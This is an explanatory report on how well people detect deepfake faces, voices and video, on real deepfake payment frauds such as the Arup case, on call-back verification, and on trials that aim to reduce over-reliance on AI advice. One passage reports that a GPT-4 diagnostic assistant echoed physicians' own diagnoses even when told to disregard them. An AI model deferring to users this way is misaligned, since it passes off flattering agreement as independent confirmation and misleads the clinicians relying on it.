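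Mai and colleagues used an older speech program and one female speaker in each language. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone 220 speakers. They asked 300 listeners whether single clips, half of them clones, were real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the real voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones.

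Another 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80 per cent of the time. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the median listener said yes only 11 per cent of the time, so listeners were not simply saying yes to everything. Judging identity is closer to the clerk's task of deciding whether her director is speaking, but she may have known the director's voice for years, while these listeners had only a short clip of a stranger.

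Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57 per cent for clips read from a script and 77 per cent for unscripted answers. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This advice is sensible but untested, because listeners in the study could not ask questions. The researchers also could not fully separate the effect of unscripted speech from that of length.

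Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 listening game with fakes from 138 speech systems, many of them recent. Half the clips were genuine. The 1,768 players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 per cent in 2021, but they accepted 64.1 per cent of the genuine clips, down from 72.7 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people can hear the signs of synthesis as well as before, but have become more suspicious of real speech.

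The players seem to have become worse at telling fake clips from genuine ones. On those figures, their sensitivity (d′, a measure from signal detection theory) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. They caught nearly the same share of fakes only because they had become more willing to call any clip fake. The 2026 game also used newer collections of genuine recordings, which may be harder to recognise as genuine, and this may explain part of the change.

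Players found fakes from commercial services the hardest to detect, catching only 61.3 per cent of them. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells such a service. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that its listeners erred towards trust rather than suspicion, tending to call cloned voices human.

### Video

People have done better with video of politicians they know well. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) reported five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. In one, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, knowing that half were fake. They were right 57 per cent of the time with transcripts, 81 per cent with audio, and about 86 per cent with video and sound. In another experiment, where 60 per cent of the videos were fake, participants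 caught 83 per cent of Trump and Biden fakes voiced by an actor but 72 per cent of those with a computer-generated voice.

Participants in the experiments above were all looking for fakes. In the last experiment, Groh and colleagues only asked 200 people what came to mind after each clip. Participants expressed suspicion about 32.4 per cent of the fake videos and 6 per cent of the real ones. With audio alone, they expressed suspicion about 13 per cent of the fake recordings and 8.6 per cent of the real ones. Fake voices therefore prompted only slightly more suspicion than real ones, although some people may have had doubts they did not mention.

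The fakes in Groh's experiments altered footage of real people speaking, whereas current programs can create a whole scene from a written description. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested clips from three generators, including Google's Veo 3. Participants recognised 79 per cent of the clips animated from a still image as AI-generated, but only 43 per cent of those made from text. They also mistook 36 per cent of real footage for AI, so they could barely tell text-generated clips from real ones.

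*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a much larger test, with 16,038 clips from nine generators and 1,812 real videos. Three reviewers judged each video and could answer that they were uncertain. They recognised 60.3 per cent of the generated clips, and the rate varied widely between generators. This result is not impressive, because about nine in ten of the videos were fake and a reviewer who noticed this could have scored well by calling nearly everything generated.

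The balance between the two kinds of mistake also varies with the type of video. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that in one category participants accepted 32 per cent of the fakes and rejected 10 per cent of the genuine clips, while in another they accepted 20 per cent and rejected 28 per cent. A company that measured only missed fakes would prefer the second result, even if its staff were turning away more than a quarter of its real customers.

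### Confidence and accuracy

People tend to overestimate how well they recognise synthetic media. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged videos from two established collections of deepfakes, and their average confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, links this overconfidence to people's intentions to share videos.

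In the second of Groh's experiments, people were more often right when they were more confident. A clerk's doubt is therefore a good reason to check further, but an employer who required further checks only when staff felt unsure would miss the fakes that convinced them.

The time people take is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, wrong answers took 11.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for all answers. People probably took longer over difficult clips and still often got them wrong. Replaying a convincing fake gives them the same evidence again, whereas a programmer with doubts can run a new test.

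### Training

Training helps in many experiments, though usually not by much. Nightingale and Farid taught a new group of 219 people about common faults in synthetic faces and gave them feedback on each image, and the group's accuracy was 59 per cent. Mai and colleagues let some listeners hear five labelled fakes beforehand, which raised confidence-weighted accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined experiments on faces and found an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent in those that tried to improve detection.

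Feedback may be the most useful part of training. Mai's listeners, who got none, did not improve over 20 clips. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, accuracy on one collection of videos rose from 59.5 to 68.2 per cent when people judged the videos again after corrective feedback. Some of that gain may have come from remembering the answers, and people also changed some right answers to wrong ones. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the answer after every clip, were 67 per cent accurate in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15. But fewer than a tenth of them were still playing by round 50, and the less able players may have given up sooner. Ordinary clerks seldom get such feedback on whether a caller was genuine.

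Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that the benefits of training can last. Participants studied the visible faults in fake faces, and their accuracy improved for most of the generators. Lessons about one generator's faults usually produced larger gains than general lessons. Five months later, the researchers retested 342 of the 524 participants and found no significant decline. However, those who returned may have been more interested in the task. A retest on the same generators also cannot show how well people would cope with a new one, since learning to look for bad teeth, for example, would not help them spot the GPT-5 faces.

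Training can also increase suspicion without improving judgement. Mai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which instruction helped people catch fake faces but also led them to mistake more real faces for fakes. A training course evaluated only on the share of fakes caught can therefore look successful when its students have just become more willing to call things fake. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training on cloned voices changed listeners' brain responses but did not improve their answers. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed the field in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found mixed results for training.

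*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found that being good at spotting fake faces does not make someone good at spotting fake voices. A test with photographs is therefore a poor way to choose people to detect fake voices on the telephone.

### Working with detection software

Detection software is often more accurate than people on the kinds of fakes it was trained on. The detector that ran alongside Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5 per cent of the time, and the players 68.7 per cent. The detector's accuracy fell to about 84 per cent on fakes from one of the newer families of speech programs.

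Software can do much worse on unfamiliar material. Mai and colleagues measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Detectors did so every time when trained on the same speakers and speech program, but only 25 per cent of the time when trained on other recordings. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, and the detectors fell below that because they often mistook genuine speech for fake. Individual listeners scored about 75 per cent. Averaging the answers of roughly 25 listeners per clip raised this to about 95 per cent, but few companies could ask 25 people to listen to each call.

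Whether people or programs are better at recognising fakes also depends on the medium. The University of Florida (2026) reports a study in which programs were up to 97 per cent accurate on photographs of faces, while people did no better than chance. On video, the programs performed at chance and people did better. A company therefore can't assume that either software or a person should always have the final say.

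An experiment by Groh and others directly tested how people use a detector's verdict. Participants judged whether a video was fake, saw a leading detection model's estimate of the probability that it was, and could then change their answer. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022) concludes that people who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone. But wrong predictions often made them less accurate. People and the model tended to make different mistakes, so some participants must have changed a correct answer because the model disagreed.

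How much people added to the model is less clear. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports accuracy of 66 per cent for people alone, 73 per cent for people with the model's help and 65 per cent for the model, based on its score in a public competition. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data from one of the two experiments, puts the model's accuracy on its 54 videos at 78 per cent. If that is the fairer comparison, the average participant would have done better by accepting all the model's verdicts, which would match the average result in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. *Beyond AI advice* instead favours having people and the model judge separately and then combining their answers, so that neither influences the other.

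### From the laboratory to a payments desk

A payments clerk expects almost every caller to be genuine, whereas half the clips in most of these experiments were fake. Suppose she judges voices as well as Barrington's listeners did and takes 10,000 calls, ten of them from cloned voices. She would catch about six of the clones but also doubt about 3,260 genuine callers. No office could work with that many false alarms, so she would demand stronger evidence before doubting a caller. If she doubted only 1 per cent of genuine callers, with the same ability to tell cloned voices from real ones, she would catch about 5 per cent of clones. These are rough figures from group averages.

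Software would help her but not solve the problem. A detector that correctly classified 94.5 per cent of both genuine and fake calls would catch nine or ten of the ten clones but raise about 550 false alarms. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct. The hospital records suggest how staff respond to such alerts.

Groh and colleagues varied the share of fakes, and their result seems to contradict this reasoning. Among 1,006 people, those who saw 20 per cent fakes caught about 6 percentage points more of them than those who saw 80 per cent. Radiologists and luggage searchers, by contrast, missed more targets when targets were rare. The difference is probably because Groh's participants did not know the share of fakes and got no feedback that would have taught them. They may have expected about half the speeches to be fake and tried to balance their answers. A clerk, however, learns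 from years of ordinary calls that fakes are rare. Even 20 per cent is also far more than she would meet, so the experiment with people who had not been asked about fakes is probably a better guide to her first reaction.

The clerk also has advantages that participants in the experiments lacked. She may know that her director is on a flight, that the supplier has already been paid, or that he never telephones about invoices. Groh's participants did little better than chance with transcripts alone, but they were judging political speeches, and few can have known what a president was doing that week. The clerk can also ask a question that only the director could answer and take time to check the reply. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had the same kind of advantage.

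All the results above come from recordings, but a clerk may have to judge a fake during a live call. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) notes that video fakes produced during a live call were still of lower quality than those made in advance. That should make them easier to spot, but a caller can also hurry the clerk, flatter her or blame a bad connection. The experiments also do not cover forged receipts, identity papers or photographs of insurance damage. A reviewer's success with faces is a weak guide to these, because a document can look perfect and still contain an invoice number the supplier never issued.

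## Fraud reports in which synthetic media met a human check

Criminals have used fake faces and voices to deceive employees who handle payments. The best-documented case is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm whose Hong Kong office lost about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in January 2024. Police and company statements can show what an employee accepted as proof, which an experiment with short clips cannot. These statements are weaker evidence about the technology used, because a victim who remembers a familiar voice can't tell whether a computer produced it.

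### The Arup fraud

In mid-January an employee in the office's finance department received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer (CFO) in the United Kingdom. The message asked for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers* reports that the employee suspected phishing, a fraud in which a message imitates a trusted sender. He was right, and calling the real CFO would probably have ended the fraud at that point.

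Instead he joined a group video meeting at the sender's invitation. He saw and heard what seemed to be the CFO and other colleagues, and was convinced. Everyone else was an imitation, according to Baron Chan, a police superintendent quoted in TRT World's *Deepfake impersonators scam multinational firm into paying millions*. Chan said the criminals had found video and audio of the staff on YouTube and used deepfake technology to copy their voices. They had recorded everything in advance, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The criminals had him introduce himself, which may have made the meeting feel live, then gave their instructions and ended the call abruptly.

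The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the criminals sent further payment instructions by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging more than HK$13 million each. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January, after he had made all 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

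The criminals had also approached two or three other employees, but police gave no details. If any of them refused to cooperate, the human check worked in those cases.

Arup identified itself as the victim in May 2024. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the criminals had used fake voices and images and had not compromised any internal systems. The company and the police therefore agree that the media were synthetic, but the government's reply gives only the police's belief about how the criminals made them, not the technical evidence. Some retellings add to this account. *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama*, an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, says the fake colleagues answered the employee's questions, which contradicts the police. If the police are right, asking the CFO a question might have exposed the recording.

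### Why the meeting reassured him

The employee doubted the first message, but the further evidence he saw came from the same people. They sent the invitation and decided who would appear. He treated a face and a voice as proof of identity, and the criminals could fake both.

A check is informative only if a fake request is less likely to pass it than a genuine one. Suppose he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the message was fake, and that a genuine meeting would always look genuine. If he believed criminals could stage a convincing meeting in one attempt in 1,000, the meeting should have cut his estimate to 0.1 per cent. If they can do it half the time, his estimate should have fallen only to 33 per cent, which is still far too high for a payment of any size. His reasoning may have been sound a few years earlier, when faking a roomful of colleagues was close to impossible.

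The colleagues on the screen must have seemed to confirm one another, but the same criminals had produced them all. The approvers of the Revlon payment also falsely reassured each other, although nobody was deceiving them. A maker-checker rule would have protected Arup only if the second person had looked for evidence outside the meeting, because a checker who joined it would have seen the same fake CFO.

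The employee also had 15 occasions to stop. However, the criminals controlled the channel used for the later instructions too, and because the transaction was supposedly secret, he had a reason not to mention it to the colleagues who could have told him it did not exist.

### Other frauds that succeeded

In 2019 an executive at a British energy firm sent about $240,000 to criminals after a telephone call. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, alleged that they had used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive, and its fraud expert believed they had used commercial voice software. Khaleej Times' *Deepfake fraud* (2026) reports the use of AI as fact, but it is only alleged. The victim thought he recognised his boss's slight German accent and manner of speaking, though a good human mimic might also have fooled him.

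Hong Kong police had a second video case in May 2024. An employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the CFO of its UK head office, then spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with the "fake boss". The employee was told to send nearly HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe the criminal altered public videos of the CFO and played them during the meeting, much as in the Arup case.

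The same kind of fraud happened in Singapore in 2025, when a finance officer at a multinational company sent about $500,000 after a video call with people who appeared to be executives. CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025* bases its account on Tookitaki, a company that sells fraud-detection software, but also says that Singapore's police described the fraud as one of the most convincing AI impersonations they had seen. The police description makes synthetic media likely, though a second-hand report cannot show how they established that AI was used.

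Much larger losses followed in Hong Kong, where the biggest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that scammers used deepfake technology to impersonate an acquaintance of the victim and redirect transfers of virtual assets.

Fraudsters do not always need a fake face or voice. In 2026 a Hong Kong employee sent HK$14.5 million after a call that appeared to come from an overseas chief executive, according to The Standard's *Police arrest 61 in citywide crackdown as phone scams surge*. The criminals had altered the caller ID, and the newspaper mentions no synthetic voice. The fraud came to light only because the bank raised the transfer with the parent company. A familiar number seems to have persuaded the employee, as familiar faces did at Arup.

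### Attempts that failed

In 2024 someone telephoned an executive at the carmaker Ferrari and imitated its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. CIOL, citing the World Economic Forum, reports that the call ended after the executive asked something only Vigna would know. Press reports at the time said the question was about a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The question let the executive test the caller's identity without having to judge the accent.

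The advertising group WPP escaped a more elaborate attempt the same year. The criminals set up a fake WhatsApp account and a Microsoft Teams meeting, and used a cloned voice and edited YouTube footage to impersonate a senior executive. Storyfa (2024), repeating a report in the *Guardian*, identifies the executive as Mark Read, WPP's chief executive, who later warned colleagues about such calls. CIOL attributes the scam's failure to an employee's suspicion. This case is weaker evidence for the value of asking questions than the Ferrari case, because neither account explains what made the employee suspicious or whether anyone called Read back.

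ETV Bharat's *Nashik Woman Targeted In Deepfake Video Call Scam* (2026) reports that a mother in the Indian city of Nashik received a video call in November 2026 from someone with her daughter's face and voice, who asked for money for tuition fees. Her daughter was at home for the Diwali holidays, and the caller hung up when the mother asked about this. Police warned the public about deepfakes, but the article describes the fake video as alleged.

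The table compares the business cases by what exposed each fraud and how good the evidence of synthetic media is.

| Case | Money sent | What exposed it | Evidence of synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK energy firm, 2019 | About $240,000 | Suspicion after the payment | Insurer's belief |
| Arup, 2024 | About HK$200 million | Employee contacted headquarters | Company and police statements |
| Hong Kong trading company, 2024 | Nearly HK$4 million | Not reported | Police belief |
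| Ferrari, 2024 | None | A personal question | Press reports |
| WPP, 2024 | None | Employee's suspicion | Press reports |
| Singapore company, 2025 | About $500,000 | Not reported by CIOL | Police view, reported second-hand |
| Hong Kong caller-ID fraud, 2026 | HK$14.5 million | Bank contacted parent company | None reported |

These few cases cannot show how often questions work, because companies rarely publicise failed fraud attempts and no one can count the impostors who guessed the right answer.

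### Fake documents at the bank

Criminals who persuade an employee to pay also need accounts to receive the money. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks that criminals were opening accounts with identity documents made or altered by AI. The agency had seen an increase in banks' reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023 (FinCEN, 2024). It did not say how many reports it had received, and the increase may partly reflect banks' growing awareness.

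Banks often found the fakes by rechecking the documents customers had used to open accounts, so at least some fakes had passed the first check. Sometimes the customer's behaviour prompted the second check, for instance when a new account made many rapid payments or sent money abroad as soon as it arrived. An image search might then find the customer's photograph in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. The original reviewer could not have learned about the behaviour or the gallery match by examining the photograph alone.

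FinCEN recommends live checks, in which customers confirm their identity by audio or video, but acknowledges that criminals may have tools to generate answers. It therefore also tells banks to watch for customers who report repeated technical problems or ask to switch communication methods during the check. Honest customers have bad connections too, so these signs justify a closer look but don't prove fraud.

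### What the official counts include

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first from the bureau's internet crime centre to count complaints involving AI separately. It recorded 22,364 such complaints, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses reported to the centre that year. Investment scams made up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses.

The figures for frauds like the one at Arup are much smaller. The FBI calls these frauds business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to obtain payments.

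| FBI complaints, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every type of crime | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million |

On these figures, AI was involved in about 1 per cent of losses from business email compromise. That could be far too low. According to PPC Land, a complaint gets the AI label only if the complainant mentions AI, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the label also covers emails written with a chatbot, and some victims may blame AI for an ordinary impersonation. The number of fake voices and faces used against companies could therefore be higher or lower than the 135 complaints.

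Figures for deepfake fraud in Hong Kong depend heavily on who is counting. In 2024 a legislator cited a study in which deepfake scams in the city had reportedly increased tenfold in a year. The government replied that police had received three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting them separately in 2023. The two figures cannot describe the same thing. The study may have counted attempts that software blocked, whereas the police counted reported crimes.

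The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports no deepfake scams among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026. Phone scams in those months cost victims HK$720 million, 66 per cent more than a year earlier. Criminals may have found synthetic voices unnecessary, or victims may not have recognised them. Police have little to examine unless someone keeps a recording of the call.

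Hong Kong police also keep no separate figure for blackmail involving AI, because AI is a tool and not a category of crime, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, a reply from July 2026. A few huge cases can change the totals. The HK$145 million deepfake case alone equals nearly 2 per cent of the HK$8.1 billion lost to deception in Hong Kong in 2025, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*.

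Companies that sell fraud protection publish much more dramatic figures. SC Media repeats a claim by Onfido, which sells identity checks, that deepfake fraud attempts rose by 3,000 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Khaleej Times cites a 2024 survey by Medius, a maker of payment software, in which 53 per cent of finance professionals said deepfake scams had targeted them and 43 per cent admitted falling victim. It is hard to judge how common a crime is from a growth rate without a starting number, and survey respondents may not know whether a caller was synthetic. These figures are useful as leads for someone who can obtain the underlying data, but not as estimates of how often employees are deceived.

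### Out-of-band verification

Police advice has increasingly moved away from judging the face or voice. Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026) describes an Interpol campaign that tells people to end the call and contact the supposed sender through a trusted number. This is out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. If a clerk receives a video call from her finance director about an urgent payment, she should:

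1. End the call without agreeing to pay, however convincing the director seems.
2. Find the director's number in a staff directory or another record that existed before the request. She should not use a number from the call, the invitation or a recent email.
3. Dial that number herself. If the director doesn't answer, the payment waits or she contacts another authorised person in the same way.
4. Ask the director to state the payee, account and amount, and compare the answers with the request. Reading the details out and asking for a yes would make it easier to agree without listening.
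5. Record the number she dialled, the person she reached and the time. Only then should a second employee release the payment.

The order matters because the criminal controls everything in the first conversation. Once the employee dials a number from the directory, he can no longer pass her check just by producing a more convincing fake face. He has to answer the director's telephone, change the directory in advance or persuade her not to call.

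The clerk also doesn't have to recognise a fake. A company can require the call for every new payee, every change of bank details and every payment above a set amount, whether or not the clerk has doubts. A rule that required the call only when the clerk was suspicious would have failed at Arup, because the employee there lost his suspicion during the meeting. A false alarm causes little trouble, since a genuine director only has to answer the telephone.

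A rough calculation suggests that such calls are worthwhile even when fraud is rare. The average loss in business email compromise complaints to the FBI is about $123,000. If a call costs $10 in staff time and always exposes fraud when it is present, it pays for itself when more than about one request in 12,300 is fraudulent. If calls expose only half of frauds, the threshold is about one in 6,150. The fraud rate would have to be higher for calls to pay for themselves at small businesses that make smaller payments, and the average loss covers only cases reported to the FBI.

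Hong Kong's police also recommend asking a caller to turn their head and watching for faults in the picture. This relies on the employee's eyesight, and it will become less useful as live face-swapping improves. A personal question is better, but only if the answer is private. ETV Bharat reports experts' advice to ask about childhood memories or the names of pets, but a criminal could find some of these answers on the same social media pages that supplied the photographs. A company can use a personal question to end a call quickly, as at Ferrari, and still require a call-back before it pays.

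### How a call-back can fail

A call-back fails if a criminal controls the trusted channel. In July 2026 a thief took over a Hong Kong man's WhatsApp account and sent his child voice messages asking for money. 香港中通社's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026), a report by a Hong Kong news agency, says the voice and way of speaking seemed extremely similar to the father's. The child made repeated transfers totalling more than HK$10 million, and learned of the fraud only when police made contact. Police warned that scammers may use AI to imitate relatives' voices, but did not confirm that this one had.

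The thief had hijacked a genuine account that the victim had every reason to recognise, so a reply on WhatsApp would have gone to the thief. An ordinary telephone call to the father would probably have exposed him. A second channel is useful only if the same break-in does not compromise both. Police had received more than 150 reports of fraud through hijacked WhatsApp accounts in two weeks, with total losses above HK$26 million.

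Telephone numbers are not completely safe either. In SIM swapping, a criminal gets a telephone company to move someone's number to a SIM card he controls, so calls to that number reach him. The FBI received 971 complaints about this in 2025. Faking a caller ID changes the number displayed on an incoming call but does not redirect calls made to that number. An employee who sees the chief executive's number on her screen therefore has not verified who is calling, but she could usually defeat the trick by dialling the number herself.

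Criminals can also falsify the company's records before they ask for money. A criminal posing as a supplier might write in March to report a new telephone number, and in May to report a new bank account. If the clerk calls the number on file to check the change of account, the criminal answers. Companies therefore need to confirm new contact details through the old ones, as carefully as they confirm a new bank account.

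More often, nobody makes the call. Impostors claim an emergency, demand secrecy or discourage the employee from contacting anyone else. The employee may also worry more about annoying the chief executive than about a kind of fraud she has never seen. Santiago Pontiroli of the security company Acronis told Khaleej Times that urgency and attempts to bypass normal approval were the most consistent signs of such scams. His company sells security products, but the Arup and Hong Kong caller-ID cases fit his description.

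An employer can reduce this pressure by making the call compulsory for everyone, including the chief executive, whose authority the impostor wants to exploit. Payment software can also hold money for a new account until someone records the call, but a busy clerk could enter the directory number and a time without dialling. The company would therefore have to check some of the records against its telephone logs.

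Even a properly made call confirms only who is asking. If a criminal has deceived the real finance director, the director will confirm the payment in good faith. The call-back rule also offers little protection against the investment scams that account for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, because many victims are dealing with a stranger and have no trusted number to call.

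## Trials of ways to make human review more reliable

A payments clerk can call her director back instead of judging whether his face on a video call was real. People who review a machine's diagnoses or loan proposals usually have nobody to call, so researchers have tried to improve either their judgement or their working conditions. A good test of these remedies also measures how often reviewers reject correct advice, because a remedy that only makes them more suspicious is no improvement.

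### Answering before the machine

Cognitive forcing usually works by delaying or withholding the machine's advice. A loan officer who has already written "refuse" will notice the disagreement when the system proposes approval, but one who sees the proposal first may look only for reasons to agree with it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early support for the idea. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI gave correct advice three times in four. The rest of the time, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table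 shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Meals | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled people's success when the advice was wrong, but they still did much worse than people given no advice. The three versions, which included making people answer first and making them wait, did not differ significantly.

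Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that cognitive forcing made people slightly worse at using correct advice. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time when the advice was correct, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the advice immediately. That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, cognitive forcing improves accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. If 1 per cent were wrong, it would be worthwhile only if a mistake did at least 26 times as much harm when the advice was wrong as when it was correct.

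Participants also found the cognitive forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an employer who chose a design by surveying staff could easily pick a bad one. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, the designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought improve from 2 to 11 per cent when the AI's advice was wrong. Other participants showed no clear gain.

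In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians should see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. The trial used 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent, which rose to 82 per cent after they saw the AI's analysis and could revise. The 3-point gap in final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did about 9 points better.

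The AI averaged about 87 per cent by itself, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial is therefore a weak test of whether answering first protects physicians from wrong advice. The improvement from 75 to 82 per cent may also be partly due to these physicians looking at each case a second time.

Having physicians answer first created another problem. They pasted their answers into the AI before it gave its own, and it tended to agree with them even when instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI had. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A hospital that wants two opinions should hide the physician's answer from the AI until the AI has recorded its own.

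In the heart-sounds trial, where the advice did become wrong, participants who answered first were less accurate than those who saw the advice first. Answering first may help only when people have good reason to trust their own answer. Buçinca's participants could see the overlooked ingredient in the photograph, but physicians who heard an unclear heart sound seem to have doubted themselves. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation. All three tests were artificial, and none followed reviewers through ordinary work.

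### Cues about accuracy

A nudge changes how people see a choice without taking any option away. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one with 72 physicians who already had training in AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, preprint, June 2026). They asked each physician to diagnose six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

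Half of the physicians also received two cues. One reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to show them roughly how often to expect errors. The other was a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. In the group's 2025 trial, which used an older ChatGPT, wrong recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points.

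Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light is more than a nudge, since it adds a second automatic check and directs the physician's attention to the cases that fail it. It will work only if the other models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT. They had a good chance of spotting errors that researchers had inserted into ChatGPT's answers by hand, but models trained on similar text may also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes naturally. A green light would then make the physician less likely to notice the mistake. A trial using naturally occurring mistakes would be a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

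### Explanations

Explanations can mislead reviewers who assume that a system is competent because it gives reasons. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, including one in which the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another experiment he cites, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

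Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the answer much quicker to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a simulated AI that helped people solve mazes. In easy mazes, explanations made no clear difference, since people could check the answer without them. In hard mazes, an explanation that traced the proposed route reduced over-reliance, because people could see where the route ran into a wall. The benefit shrank when the researchers made the explanation hard to follow.

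*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to advice the harder it is to verify. A system that proposes paying an invoice could highlight the amount and account number on the original document, which the checker can compare with the payment in seconds. A paragraph on why the payment appears routine would give the checker more to read but nothing to compare with the payment. Highlighting won't help if the invoice itself is forged. Most of the evidence on explanations comes from online or laboratory tasks, so developers can't assume that an explanation that helped people with a maze task will also help them review loans.

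### Seeded errors

Real threats are rare, so airports also show screeners artificial ones. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, a message immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, she inspects the bag again with the inserted image removed. The system also records the artificial threats she misses. Airports typically insert artificial threats into the images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags.

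*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides strong field evidence that seeded errors can measure how well people detect real ones. The study examined 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who detected more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch testers who tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The study checked this because the images could have been a poor measure of skill, as screeners at one airport thought that about a third looked unrealistic.

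A fair measurement requires many images, because some threats are much easier to see than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Buser and colleagues found that their data followed this formula, and that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum. They recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the screener. By the formula, 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390. At the airport's target rate of 2.9 artificial threats per 100 bags, a screener would have to inspect about 13,000 bags to reach 0.9, so managers who discipline someone over a bad week are mostly responding to chance.

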